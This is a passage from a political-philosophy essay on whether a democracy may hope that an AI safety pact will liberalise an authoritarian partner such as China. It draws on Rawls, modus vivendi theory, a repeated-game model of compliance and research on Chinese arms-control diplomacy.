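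The second criterion is how the society treats its own members. Its laws must secure basic human rights for everyone, including security, subsistence, personal property, freedom from forced labour, and enough liberty of conscience for religious minorities to practise their faith without fear. The laws must also impose real moral duties, which people can recognise as more than orders backed by force. Judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common idea of justice, and must be willing to defend the law in public. The society must consult its members through groups that represent them, and its government must give dissenters a serious reply.

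On the first criterion, China's record is mixed. It has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan, and in 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its sweeping claims in the South China Sea. Beijing says Taiwan is part of China, so in its view a threat to use force there is not aggression against another society.

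The evidence on human rights is more damaging. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, and that allegations of torture were credible. The Chinese government rejected the report and says the detention sites were vocational training centres that helped prevent terrorism. The UN office could not investigate freely in Xinjiang and relied on official documents, satellite images and interviews with people who had been there. Even without the allegations of torture, detaining people for ordinary religious practice would violate the rights on Rawls's list.

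China has institutions for consultation, including people's congresses, an advisory conference of approved groups, and offices that receive petitions. *Decent Democratic Centralism* (2005) considers whether a reformed version of China's official system could be legitimate, using Rawls's idea of decency as one of its standards. Under democratic centralism, members may debate a question until the leadership decides it, and then everyone must carry out the decision. The article is about what this system might become, so even if its argument succeeds, it does not show that China is decent now.

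China's treatment of dissent is a serious obstacle to calling its government decent in Rawls's sense. In 2008 the writer Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto that called for elections, independent courts and free speech. A decent government would have had to answer its arguments, but a Chinese court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison for inciting subversion, and he died in custody in 2017. Rawls also remarks in a footnote that some rulers have consulted their subjects only to secure their loyalty or gauge the strength of the opposition, which he would not count as decent consultation.

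Shang points out that Rawls's list of human rights proper, Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, leaves out free expression (Article 19) and peaceful assembly (Article 20). A government could therefore honor every right on the list while silencing the dissent that makes a decent society worth respecting. Shang wants a stricter test that separates truly decent societies from authoritarian ones that only resemble them. China would fail that test, and it also seems to fail Rawls's own, because he requires governments to reply to dissenters.

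Kok-Chor Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, suggests that the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia come close to Rawls's description. He does not mention China, but he meant these countries only as illustrations. *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020), an opinion article in The Japan Times, says that China and Russia now resemble what Rawls called outlaw states. Rawls mostly uses that term for aggressive regimes, but also for a peaceful state whose policy is to violate a minority's human rights. If the UN office is right about Xinjiang, China fits the term whatever it intends towards Taiwan.

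### What Rawls wants from outlaw states

Rawls gives the government of an outlaw state much less protection from outside pressure. In section 13.3 he says that liberal and decent peoples must first defend themselves against outlaw states, and in the long run should aim to bring every society to honour the principles that liberal and decent peoples share. They may do much more than hope for this change. They may publicise a regime's abuses, deny it economic help and exclude it from beneficial forms of cooperation. In grave cases they may even use force to protect human rights.

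But Rawls would be satisfied if every society became either liberal or decent. A democracy that followed him would want China to stop persecuting minorities and start answering its dissenters, but it would not have to insist on competitive elections. It could still hope that a decent China would later become liberal, while accepting that this might never happen.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls says that pressure on an outlaw regime may need to be backed by excluding it from cooperation, and he leaves that decision to political judgment. The Japan Times makes him stricter than the book does, describing him as believing that decent peoples should have no dealings with outlaw states except through joint efforts to reform them. That rule would forbid most safety pacts with such states. But a pact to prevent an AI catastrophe would help a democracy defend itself, which Rawls calls its most urgent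 task. It would also benefit the regime's victims, who are as exposed to a catastrophe as anyone else.

Rawls also thinks that contact might improve even a very cruel society. In a footnote he imagines a society like the Aztecs', which is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He looks for a tactful way to persuade it to stop. He suggests that if people encounter liberal culture "in a positive way", they may become ready to accept its principles and may violate human rights less often.

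Even if it is respectful to hope that another society will change its values, that doesn't justify hiding a plan to change them inside a safety pact. Rawls wants liberal and decent peoples to expose abuses in a public forum. Even during a war, he says, their leaders should openly show what kind of peace and relations they want. A democracy that secretly chose evaluators for their political influence would be hiding the kind of relations it wants.

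### Does he tolerate too much?

Tan thinks that Rawls is too generous to decent societies. He argues that Rawls's toleration restricts liberal governments' judgments as well as their actions, because it requires them to accept non-liberal governments as legitimate. Tan may overstate the restriction, since Rawls gives liberal peoples a right to object. But he is right that Rawls would have liberal peoples recognise some governments as equals even though those governments deny their members equal political rights.

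Rawls defends this by comparing it with toleration inside a liberal country, where the state respects citizens' different religions and philosophies. Tan objects in an earlier review, *Critical Notice* (2001), that a liberal state does not tolerate alternatives to liberal politics itself. It may tolerate a church that teaches women to obey men, for example, but it will not let the church take away women's right to vote.

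A woman who dislikes her church can also leave it and remain a citizen with full rights. Leaving a country is much harder, because she may lose her language, friends and family. Rawls requires decent societies to let people emigrate, but he does not require any other country to take them in, and Tan argues that the right to emigrate is almost useless to people who have nowhere to go.

Tan also doubts that dissenters in a decent society get a fair hearing. A woman who objects to her lower status might have to speak through a male head of household, whose authority is part of what she objects to. Rawls partly anticipates this by requiring that any group representing women's fundamental interests have a majority of women, but she would still lack an equal vote.

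Much of the disagreement depends on whether principles of international justice should be justified to peoples or to individuals. Rawls imagines delegates from different peoples choosing principles without knowing how large or rich their own countries are. Tan asks why delegates from liberal peoples would not demand liberal rights for everyone. He considers the philosopher Samuel Freeman's reply that each delegate cares only about justice in their own society and needs other societies only to be decent. Tan answers that the delegates should represent individuals, who would want their freedom protected wherever they turned out to live. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks that individuals matter most, but accepting it would leave people less free to govern themselves in ways that outsiders dislike.

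Tan would let liberal states encourage reform in decent ones through education, cultural and intellectual exchanges, and trade incentives, including some that Rawls rejects, but he does not conclude that they should invade. He would probably welcome an open seminar on whistleblowing. But he expects liberal governments to give reasons for their criticisms, answer replies in good faith, and accept criticism of their own illiberal practices. Secretly choosing impressionable engineers would not meet that standard, because it gives the partner no argument to answer.

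### Is the hope condescending?

Audard's *Peace or Justice?* (2006) raises nearly the opposite worry. She quotes Rawls's hope in section 7.3 and says that expecting liberal democracy to appeal to everyone is characteristic of cultural imperialism, even in a "soft" form that relies on respect and persuasion. She writes that, for some critics, it echoes the colonial idea that non-liberal societies were uncivilised. She suspects Rawls of treating the history of particular countries as a universal standard, without consulting the societies expected to adopt it. Bargaining and compromise might better preserve both sides' self-respect, because neither would have to accept the other's principles.

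Her criticism is more convincing against a confident prediction than against a hope. Someone who is sure China will eventually resemble Denmark has little reason to listen to Chinese people who want something else. Rawls believed liberal democracy was superior, but he wrote only that a respected society "may be more likely" to see its advantages. We can hope a friend will change her mind about religion while taking her reasons seriously and expecting to lose the argument.

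It would be strange to think torture is wrong but not care whether other countries give it up. People who hold a moral belief usually want others to share it, and they can want this without thinking the others are stupid or backward.

Audard is right, though, that the hope can make officials arrogant. Suppose Chinese evaluators visit an American laboratory and find that its managers ignore safety warnings from junior staff. American officials who assume that only the Chinese have anything to learn from the visits may dismiss the finding as propaganda. That would be disrespectful, and the officials might also miss a dangerous fault.

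### If a democracy may hope, may its partner?

Suppose China signs the same pact hoping to change American values. Its officials expect American evaluators to see Beijing shut down a dangerous AI system in an afternoon while Congress argues for months about a similar one. They hope the evaluators will conclude that elections and independent courts are luxuries, and that other Americans will gradually come to agree.

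If a democracy such as the United States may hope that contact will weaken its partner's belief in one-party rule, the partner seems equally entitled to hope that contact will weaken Americans' belief in democracy. Moscow could have defended its hope that communism would replace capitalism on the same grounds. The democracy could not call its partner's hope bad faith while excusing its own, and it would have to accept that its own evaluators might come home with different political views. Williams appeals to the golden rule, arguing that liberal societies that expect others not to interfere with their political order should not interfere with the political order of others.

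Many people will feel that the two hopes are not equal, because liberal values are better. Tan's argument supports this reply, since anyone who believes a political theory must also believe that theories contradicting it are false. If liberals are right, it is better to hope that political prisoners will go free than to hope for more of them. Hoping for more political prisoners is bad, even if the person hoping never acts on it.

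But the two governments cannot use this reply to settle what each may do to the other, because they disagree about whose values are better. A Chinese official may sincerely believe that Communist Party rule lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty and that competitive elections would bring disorder. If the side with better values may secretly influence the other, he will conclude that his side may do so. Rawls says that a people proposing a principle for relations between peoples must think it reasonable for the others to accept it, and the principle that the better side may use secret influence would fail that test.

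The two hopes differ in a way that does not depend on already thinking liberal values better. People in a liberal society can argue against liberalism and vote for a party that wants to undo it. A Chinese student in Ohio can publish an essay praising the Communist Party, but an American student in Beijing cannot found a party to compete with it. A move towards liberal values is therefore easier to reverse than a move away from them, which gives someone who is unsure which system is better a reason to prefer it. The Chinese official could answer that he values stability because it prevents such reversals. Still, the difference gives the democracy some reason to regard its hope as better, though not to pursue that hope secretly.

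### Persuasion and manipulation

Another reply to the symmetry objection is that only the means matter. Both governments may hope for what they like and argue for it openly, but neither may manipulate the other's people. Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as a kind of pressure.

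The whistleblowing seminar is persuasion if the engineers know its purpose and can disagree without losing anything. But an evaluator who notices that a young engineer is lonely and befriends him to change his politics is manipulating him, even if everything she tells him about democracy is true. A paid fellowship at an American university is harder to judge, because a grateful guest may be slow to criticise his hosts. It is easier to defend if he knows who is paying and why, and if his place does not depend on his opinions.

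American law already draws a rough line of this kind. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and disclose it, but generally lets them argue their case. China is stricter, and since 2017 has required foreign non-profits to register with the police and banned them from political activity. A democracy that relies on open persuasion may therefore give Chinese officials more opportunity to address its citizens than it gets in return. It can accept this imbalance and still hold evaluators to the pact's limits, and its newspapers and private citizens can go on criticising China elsewhere.

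Judging a hope only by the means used to pursue it would excuse even the hope that a minority will lose its rights, as long as no one acts on it, because a hope that no one acts on involves no means. Such a hope may not wrong the other government under the pact, but it is still a bad thing to hope for.

The approach also leaves out the risk to the people it persuades. Honest arguments may convince a Chinese engineer that his laboratory needs an independent press to report its failures. If he says so at home, he could lose his job or his freedom, while the evaluators who convinced him are safe in another country. A democracy that respects him would tell him beforehand what the seminar is about and make it easy for him to stay away.

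### Whose values would change?

Speaking of a democracy's hope to change "China's values" can be misleading, because the Chinese government and its people do not always want the same things. Chinese citizens wrote Charter 08. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank paper to oppose censorship and Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. Hoping that the government will stop imprisoning such people does not mean hoping that they will adopt foreign values, since they have already said what they want.

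When Rawls discusses war, he holds an outlaw state's leaders responsible for starting it, not ordinary civilians, who did not make the decision and whom the state often keeps in ignorance. Tan similarly argues, about economic policy, that citizens of undemocratic countries have often had no chance to consent to what their governments do. Respecting the Chinese people therefore does not always mean wanting what their government wants.

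But a democracy cannot assume that most Chinese people secretly agree with it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published two survey experiments on support for the Communist Party in The China Quarterly in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Party. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view about the Party. By this method, support was between 50 and 70 per cent.

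The experiments suggest that fear hides a good deal of opposition, but also that the Party has many real supporters. True support could be even lower than the experiments indicate, because some people may not have trusted the lists either. Support for the Party also doesn't show what people think about particular freedoms. A supporter may want more independent courts, and someone else may oppose the Party because he wants a stricter government.

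Given this uncertainty, a democracy would show more respect by hoping that Chinese people become able to say what they want and get an answer from their government. They might then choose liberal democracy or keep a reformed version of one-party rule. Shang thinks a truly decent people should be free to keep its non-liberal institutions if they reflect its collective decision.

A Chinese official could object that open political argument is itself a liberal value, so this hope is less neutral than it sounds. He would be partly right, but Rawls expects even Kazanistan to allow dissent and respond to it. Article 35 of China's constitution also promises citizens freedom of speech, so Chinese law already includes part of what the democracy would be hoping for.

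## Should a narrow pact be valued for its own sake?

A democracy has good reason to value a narrow pact for helping to prevent catastrophe and keep the peace, even if its partner never becomes more liberal. Several philosophers think peace between people who disagree is worth having in itself. There is also a practical reason, because a democracy that counts on its partner's reform has less reason to keep its promises once it stops expecting reform.

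"For its own sake" can mean more than one thing. Suppose two neighbours who have been suing each other for years agree to install linked smoke alarms on both sides of their shared wall. One of them may value the agreement because it protects her house. She may also value it as a decent way to live next to a man she cannot stand, and be sorry to lose it even if her house could never burn. Or she may hope that meeting him to test the alarms will persuade him to adopt her politics.

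If she wants the agreement only to protect her house, she values it as a means. Valuing it as a way of living together comes closer to valuing it for its own sake. But she would still have either reason if she learned that he would never change how he votes. Defenders of narrow pacts mostly need reasons like these, which don't depend on the partner's politics, and they don't have to show that a rule about 72-hour incident reports is valuable in itself.

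### Peace without shared values

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray finds two ideas of toleration in the liberal tradition. Some liberals tolerate other ways of life because they believe reason will eventually lead everyone to the best one. Others look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist. Gray wants liberals to give up the search for agreement. "We do not need common values in order to live together in peace," he writes, though he thinks we do need common institutions.

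Gray's argument rests on value pluralism, the view that there are many good ways to live and that some of them can't be ranked against each other. Anyone who accepts this should welcome a partner's differences, so his argument is a reason not to hope for convergence at all, and not to value a pact for promoting it.

The argument is weaker when applied to repression. A family in Chengdu that puts duty to parents above personal independence may live as well as a Californian family that does the reverse, but jailing a man for an essay is not another way of living well. Gray would probably agree, since he believes in universal evils and calls some regimes "thoroughly illegitimate". A democracy can therefore welcome the Chengdu family's way of life and still hope that the police stop jailing people for what they write.

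In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer objects that a warrior nation might rather dominate others or die fighting than live in peace with them. Even groups that want peace may disagree about what it allows. Washington may regard its chip export controls as fair competition between states at peace, while Beijing may regard them as an attack on its development. A narrow pact avoids some of this disagreement by listing specific duties. The two governments can disagree about what coexistence means and still agree on whether a 72-hour deadline has passed.

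Ciobanu (2025), in *Two perspectives on the problem of peaceful coexistence*, compares Gray with David Mitrany, who hoped to build peace through international agencies that each did one practical job. According to Ciobanu, neither expected political consensus, and both saw institutions as temporary solutions to particular problems. An AI pact could work the same way. If the technology sped up, the two governments could shorten the reporting deadline without discussing whose constitution is better.

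John Horton, a British political theorist, defends the *modus vivendi* without relying on value pluralism. In *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi* (2018), he describes it as a practical arrangement that is nobody's first choice but that people accept from any mixture of self-interest and moral conviction. He writes mainly about a country's basic institutions, which people live with for years, so his account suits a standing system of visits and reports better than a single summit statement. He excludes arrangements that rest on serious direct threats. If one state signed because its rival had threatened to cripple its data centres, Horton would call that oppression.

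The parties to a pact can have different motives. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, counts an agreement as a *modus vivendi* if even one party accepts it for non-moral reasons. A democracy could therefore value peace on moral grounds while its partner cared only about its own safety.

The philosopher Fabian Wendt told Richard Marshall, in *why compromise why peace*, that peace is "a value of its own" and not merely a means to justice. He distinguishes between the laws that would be best and the laws people should accept when they disagree about which are best. A minister can use the same distinction to argue that her government should sign a pact with a one-party state even though one-party rule is unjust. Wendt's example of a moral reason to accept some injustice is South Africa, where the Truth and Reconciliation Commission left crimes unpunished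 after apartheid for the sake of peace. But his article *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements* (2016) argues that some such bargains are morally better than others.

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull made a similar case about states in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), arguing that states with no common government can still form a society because they share an interest in limiting violence, keeping agreements and respecting one another's independence. States can follow what he called rules of coexistence without resembling one another. The Carnegie Council places Bull in the English School of international relations, which tried to balance moral limits on states against their real interests. Bull thought people could rarely achieve much else without order, though he did not think order always outweighs justice.

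Even someone who puts justice first may have to settle for peace when the danger is great enough. Zanetti (2011) suggests that peace may become an imperative aim when justice is out of reach and failing to achieve peace threatens devastation. Judith Shklar's "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) starts from the evils that people most need to avoid and lets them disagree about the greatest good. Two governments could likewise agree on which dangers to avoid while holding different values. But Shklar considered cruelty the worst evil, especially the cruelty of armed governments towards the weak, so it is hard to cite her in support of ignoring how a partner treats its prisoners.

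### Rawls's doubt about treaties

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) uses a treaty between rival states as his standard example of a *modus vivendi*. The states draw up terms that neither would gain by breaking, and both know this. Each then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense.

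Rawls's example of a *modus vivendi* is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each side would tolerate the other only until it became dominant. His test for something better than a *modus vivendi* is whether each side would keep to the arrangement even if it became dominant.

An AI pact between the United States and China might well fail this test. Suppose one country's laboratories moved two years ahead. Its government would have to decide whether to keep admitting foreign evaluators who might learn how the laboratories did it. If it had joined the pact only out of interest, it would have no reason to admit them once its interests changed. Under the philosopher Gerald Gaus's definition of a *modus vivendi*, which Rossi quotes, each party keeps to the agreement only while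 it believes that it has the best deal it can get, or that a better one is not worth the effort.

Rawls was explaining why a constitution needs more than a bargain, not advising states against treaties. A pact that lasts only while two countries are evenly matched may still prevent a disaster during those years. His objection is stronger against the claim that a pact embodies peaceful coexistence, because two states that are both waiting for an advantage have something closer to a truce.

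Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls underestimates how well self-interest can sustain a democracy. She draws on formal models in which a party accepts losing an election because it expects to gain more from decades of democracy than from a revolt. The winners obey limits because too many citizens would otherwise turn against them. Citizens defend their opponents' rights because they may later need the same defence. Democracy can therefore survive changes in who holds power even if nobody values it on principle.

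Basu's case that democracies are robust does not extend to treaties, because she makes it by rejecting Rawls's comparison between the two. Democratic rules determine how citizens gain and lose power, and a government enforces them. States gain power outside their treaties, for example by building a better chip factory, and no higher government enforces those treaties. Overthrowing a democracy also takes many people, whereas either party to a two-state pact can break it alone.

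Part of Basu's argument does apply to pacts. Borrowing terms from the political theorist Danielle Allen, she distinguishes rivalrous self-interest, in which people ignore how their conduct affects others, from equitable self-interest, in which they restrain themselves to keep a useful relationship going. Rawls calls the shared interests behind a *modus vivendi* fortunate, but Basu replies that the parties help create them. In a safety pact, for example, a state that promptly reports an embarrassing failure gives its partner more reason to report the next one.

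### A pact as a repeated game

A simple model shows how far self-interest alone can hold a pact together. Each year, two states choose whether to comply or to race ahead in secret. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3 for that year. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. After any breach, both states race forever, a response that game theorists call a grim trigger.

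The choice depends on a state's *discount factor*, written δ, which is the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state with a δ of 0.8 treats 3 points next year as worth 2.4 now. Governments have a lower δ if they are impatient or doubt that the pact will still matter next year.

A state that always complies gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats now gets 5 + δ + δ² and so on, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general formula for the lowest δ that will sustain the pact is:

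(breach payoff − compliance payoff) ÷ (breach payoff − racing payoff)

If a technical lead raises one state's breach payoff to 9, that state needs a δ of at least (9 − 3) ÷ (9 − 1), or 0.75, to keep complying. A state with a δ of 0.6 would have kept the pact before it gained the lead and would break it afterwards, even though neither its values nor the treaty had changed. This is what worried Rawls, but a state with a δ of 0.8 would comply throughout, so a shift in power does not always destroy a bargain based on interest.

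The table keeps the breach payoff at 9 and changes one other thing at a time.

| Change to the model | Lowest δ that sustains the pact |
|---|---|
| No other change | 0.75 |
| The partner starts racing two years after the breach begins, not one | 0.87 |
| The cheat keeps enough of its lead to get 2 a year from later racing | 0.86 |
| The cheat keeps enough of its lead to get 3 a year from later racing | No δ below 1 is enough |
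| Mutual racing risks catastrophe, which lowers its payoff to −5 | 0.43 |

A fast-moving technology makes a pact harder to sustain. If both governments see a 30 per cent chance each year that a breakthrough will make the pact irrelevant, even a perfectly patient government has a δ of only 0.7. That would sustain the pact at the original payoffs, but not once a state had gained the lead, when δ must be at least 0.75. Faster inspection can help. If the partner noticed cheating and responded within six months, and the gains from cheating built up evenly, δ would be about 0.84 for each half-year, which is high enough to sustain the pact even then.

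Inspection cannot deter a state from cheating if a short sprint would give it a permanent lead. The threat in the model works by making a state that cheats worse off later, but a state with a permanent lead may never be worse off. Negotiators would have to make the sprint itself harder, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty tries to do by moving AI chips into declared facilities.

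Fear of catastrophe makes the pact easier to keep because it makes racing less attractive. In this model, the two governments need to share beliefs about the danger, but not political values. Yet fear can also weaken the threat of retaliation. A government that expects mutual racing to end in disaster may prefer falling behind to racing, and a partner that knows this can cheat without expecting punishment.

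Retaliating forever would also be reckless, because a government might mistake an accident for cheating. If both states instead race for only two years after a breach and then return to the pact, the threat is enough to deter cheating at the original payoffs when δ is at least about 0.62. But it cannot deter a state with a breach payoff of 9, which would gain 6 at once and lose at most 4 over the next two years. The larger the possible lead, the harsher the punishment has to be, and the more both sides need an incident channel that helps them tell accidents from cheating.

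### How a bargain can become a principle

Rawls thought that people who accept an arrangement as a bargain can come to value it for its own sake. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly because the alternative was endless civil strife, and over time many came to believe in it. He suggested that people can grow to support a liberal constitution in the same way.

Rawls thinks the change is possible because most people's religious and moral views are fairly loose. They can come to appreciate an institution without asking whether it fits everything else they believe. If they later notice a conflict, they may adjust their wider beliefs and keep the institution. People also tend to trust others who visibly do their part, and that trust grows as cooperation keeps succeeding. Rawls suggests that believers found it hard to keep believing that people they had long cooperated with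 on fair terms would be damned.

An AI pact starts with much weaker institutions than Rawls assumes. His institutions already secure basic liberties, take those liberties out of everyday political bargaining and encourage citizens to reason with one another in public, and people live under them all their lives. A pact brings some evaluators into laboratories twice a year and leaves the partner's censorship in place.

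It is easier to imagine trust growing in a pact, though it may lead to agreement only about safety. An official in Beijing might at first report failures because his government fears American retaliation, and later come to believe that hiding a dangerous failure is wrong. If officials in Washington came to believe this too, the two governments would be moving toward an overlapping consensus about safety. By Rawls's test, they would have reached one if each would keep reporting failures even after pulling ahead of the other.

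### Welcoming convergence without pursuing it

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some mental or social states are essentially by-products, which people cannot bring about by aiming at them directly. For example, people cannot fall asleep or be spontaneous by trying hard to. Elster applied the idea to politics through Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that serving on a jury is good for the jurors, whatever it does for the litigants. Jurors learn because they are trying to reach the right verdict. If a court told them that the trial was only an exercise in civic education, they would have little reason to take it seriously.

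Convergence can sometimes be achieved deliberately rather than as a by-product. After 1945, the Allies set out to make West Germany and Japan democratic, and succeeded. But the Allies had defeated and occupied both countries, whereas a partner in a safety pact can send its visitors home. Trust between evaluators and engineers better fits Elster's description of a by-product. If an engineer learns that an evaluator was friendly in order to change his politics, he will probably stop trusting her about the tests as well.

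Elster recognised that people can sometimes produce such states indirectly, as an insomniac does by taking a pill. A government might similarly design a pact to look concerned only with safety, while counting on trust to bring about political change. That would still be a convergence plan. Elster's idea explains why such a plan might backfire, but it does not make an indirect plan more honest than a direct one.

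Rawls and Elster together suggest a middle position. A democracy can choose every clause and every evaluator for the sake of safety, and be glad if the partner's politics also change. It can leave historians and political scientists to settle whether cooperation changes values, because it would want the same terms either way.

### If the partner never changed

A democracy can test whether it holds this position by asking whether it would keep the pact if convergence never came. The repeated game shows why its partner should care about the answer. Suppose the democracy's payoff of 3 for compliance consists of 2.5 for safety and 0.5 for the prospect of a freer partner. With a δ of 0.6, it will comply at the original breach payoff of 5. If it gives up hope, its payoff for compliance falls to 2.5 and it needs a δ of at least 0.625, so it would break the pact even though it is as patient as before.

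If the extra 0.5 came from valuing peaceful coexistence, it would remain when the partner jailed another group of dissidents. Valuing peace for its own sake therefore makes a democracy more reliable when its partner's conduct would disappoint hopes of changing that partner's values.

Ministers can test whether their government values a pact for its own sake by asking analysts to make the case for signing it on the assumption that the partner's regime will last another fifty years. If that case is too weak to win the vote, the government is relying on reform and should expect its support for the pact to weaken if reform does not come. This is a better test than what a government says at a signing ceremony, where almost any government would promise to keep the pact whether or not its partner reforms.

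The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. They kept using it after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and relations became hostile again. Both navies had a reason to avoid collisions, whatever happened in Soviet politics.

The test allows a democracy to leave a pact because of its partner's conduct. If the partner falsifies test results, the democracy may leave because the pact no longer protects it. It may also leave if it decides that the pact is helping the partner commit cruelties that a democracy cannot support. That moral limit on cooperation would apply even to a democracy that had never hoped for reform.

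### Compromises that sustain cruelty

People who value peace for its own sake may tolerate too much. Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, warns that giving peace priority over all other political values can lead people to accept horrible injustice. Gray avoids this by appealing to universal human values, but Ferrara objects that this brings back the kind of moral principle Gray had hoped to do without. He compares Gray to a pacifist who allows wars of self-defence and so has adopted a strict theory of just war.

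The objection is serious for a theory that tries to replace moral principles with bargaining, but a democracy doesn't need such a theory to defend a safety pact. Most people think that money is valuable and that some ways of getting it are wrong, and a democracy can hold the same view of peace.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tried to define the limits of acceptable compromise in the lectures *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006) and the book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that "Peace can be justified without being just." But he rules out what he calls rotten compromises, which establish or maintain regimes of cruelty and humiliation. According to Commonweal, he thinks states must avoid these "come what may".

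To judge whether a pact maintains a regime, it makes more sense to ask whether its terms help the regime to be cruel than whether they help it survive. Counting anything that helps a government survive would rule out preventing an AI catastrophe in China, or even sending vaccines, though the regime's victims need protection from catastrophes too. A clause on reporting escaped AI systems doesn't help the regime to be cruel, but one requiring each country to hand back engineers who had leaked safety failures could send people to prison for telling the truth.

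Such a clause has a grim precedent in an agreement made at Yalta in 1945, under which Britain and the United States returned Soviet citizens to Stalin's government, many by force. Some were sent to labour camps or to their deaths. An AI pact could do similar harm less visibly if evaluators shared testing methods that also helped the police find dissidents online. A democracy should check for such uses before it signs, even if the clause is labelled a safety measure.

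Margalit also judges a compromise by who the other party is. The Key Reporter's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* explains that he condemns the Munich Agreement of 1938 because Britain and France made it with Hitler, and would condemn it even if Hitler had kept his word. Commonweal adds that he finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable, because the Nazis excluded some human beings from morality altogether. China's government has no such doctrine, so this part of Margalit's argument probably does not forbid a safety pact with Beijing, even if the worst reports from Xinjiang are true, though the pact's terms could still make it rotten.

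Wendt accepts the idea of a rotten compromise but not the absolute ban on making one. He told Marshall that politicians may sometimes have to. Suppose Beijing refused to open an incident channel unless Washington returned the engineers who had leaked safety failures. If the channel were the only way to prevent an attack that would kill millions, it is hard to believe that Washington should still refuse. But ministers will be tempted to exaggerate the danger, and returning the engineers would do nothing for safety. Ministers should first have to show that no pact is possible without this clause, and that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify what will happen to the people they hand over.

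A democracy that signs a pact with no mention of political prisoners can still speak about them, grant asylum to those who escape or impose sanctions. Critics may feel that by asking for no reform it has accepted its partner's repression, but Horton points out that one can accept an arrangement's decisions as binding without believing they are right.

In practice, though, a government that prizes the pact may keep quiet about an arrest because evaluators are due to fly out the following week. It could guard against this by stating before it signs that it will keep criticizing human rights abuses and that doing so does not breach the pact, and by leaving that criticism to officials who don't help arrange the visits.

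Hoping for reform does not reliably protect the prisoners either. Officials who believe that contact is slowly changing the regime may treat each new arrest as a temporary setback and ask critics to be patient. Their hope gives them an excuse for silence that they would not have if they expected no reform.

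## Is the hope well founded, and does acting on it endanger the pact?

Only weak evidence suggests that a safety pact will make an authoritarian partner more liberal. Cooperation on security has changed what some officials and scientists thought about weapons, but seldom what they thought about elections or free speech. Acting on the hope can endanger the pact, because a partner that suspects a plan to change its values has reason to restrict visits, delay reports or leave.

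### Chinese diplomats in arms-control talks

In the 1980s and 1990s, China joined several arms-control bodies that it had long distrusted. In *Social States* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined why it accepted limits on its weapons that gave it no obvious gain in power. He studied Chinese diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the talks on a nuclear test ban, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. He concluded that growing contact with other countries' diplomats had made the Chinese more cooperative.

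According to Ambrosetti's (2010) French review of Johnston's *Social States*, Johnston carried out more than 120 interviews. He was looking for three processes: newcomers copying other delegations because they did not yet know the rules, giving way to avoid disapproval, or being persuaded of something new.

Johnston found that China copied other countries at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After China joined in 1980, its foreign ministry had to produce technical papers as other members did, so it built up a staff of arms-control experts. They competed with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment for influence, and their careers depended on the talks continuing. Disapproval seems to have mattered in 1996, when China signed the nuclear test ban and accepted stricter rules on landmines. Both restricted the army, but Chinese diplomats wanted to avoid more of the criticism that non-Western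 countries had directed at China's nuclear tests. Johnston thinks Chinese officials in the ASEAN forum were persuaded that the region's states could be secure without each looking out only for itself.

That belief is about relations between states, so someone who supports one-party rule can easily hold it. Johnston also discusses two cases in which pressure failed. China refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning landmines, and it ignored foreign appeals over human rights. China became more cooperative on arms control in the same years that its government crushed the Tiananmen protests and jailed dissidents.

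Ambrosetti doubts that anyone can neatly separate sincere persuasion from national interest. He thinks Johnston struggles to rule out the rival explanation that China's leaders used the ASEAN forum to resist American pressure. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston's interviews were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001, and that secrecy makes Chinese security policy hard to study. The interviews also ended more than a decade before Xi Jinping took power.

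Olson adds that Johnston did not consider how the contact changed the other participants. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) draws on research showing that rising powers can also influence Western states' ideas. A democracy that expects visits to change its partner's engineers has no good reason to think the visits won't change its own.

### Soviet scientists and their Western colleagues

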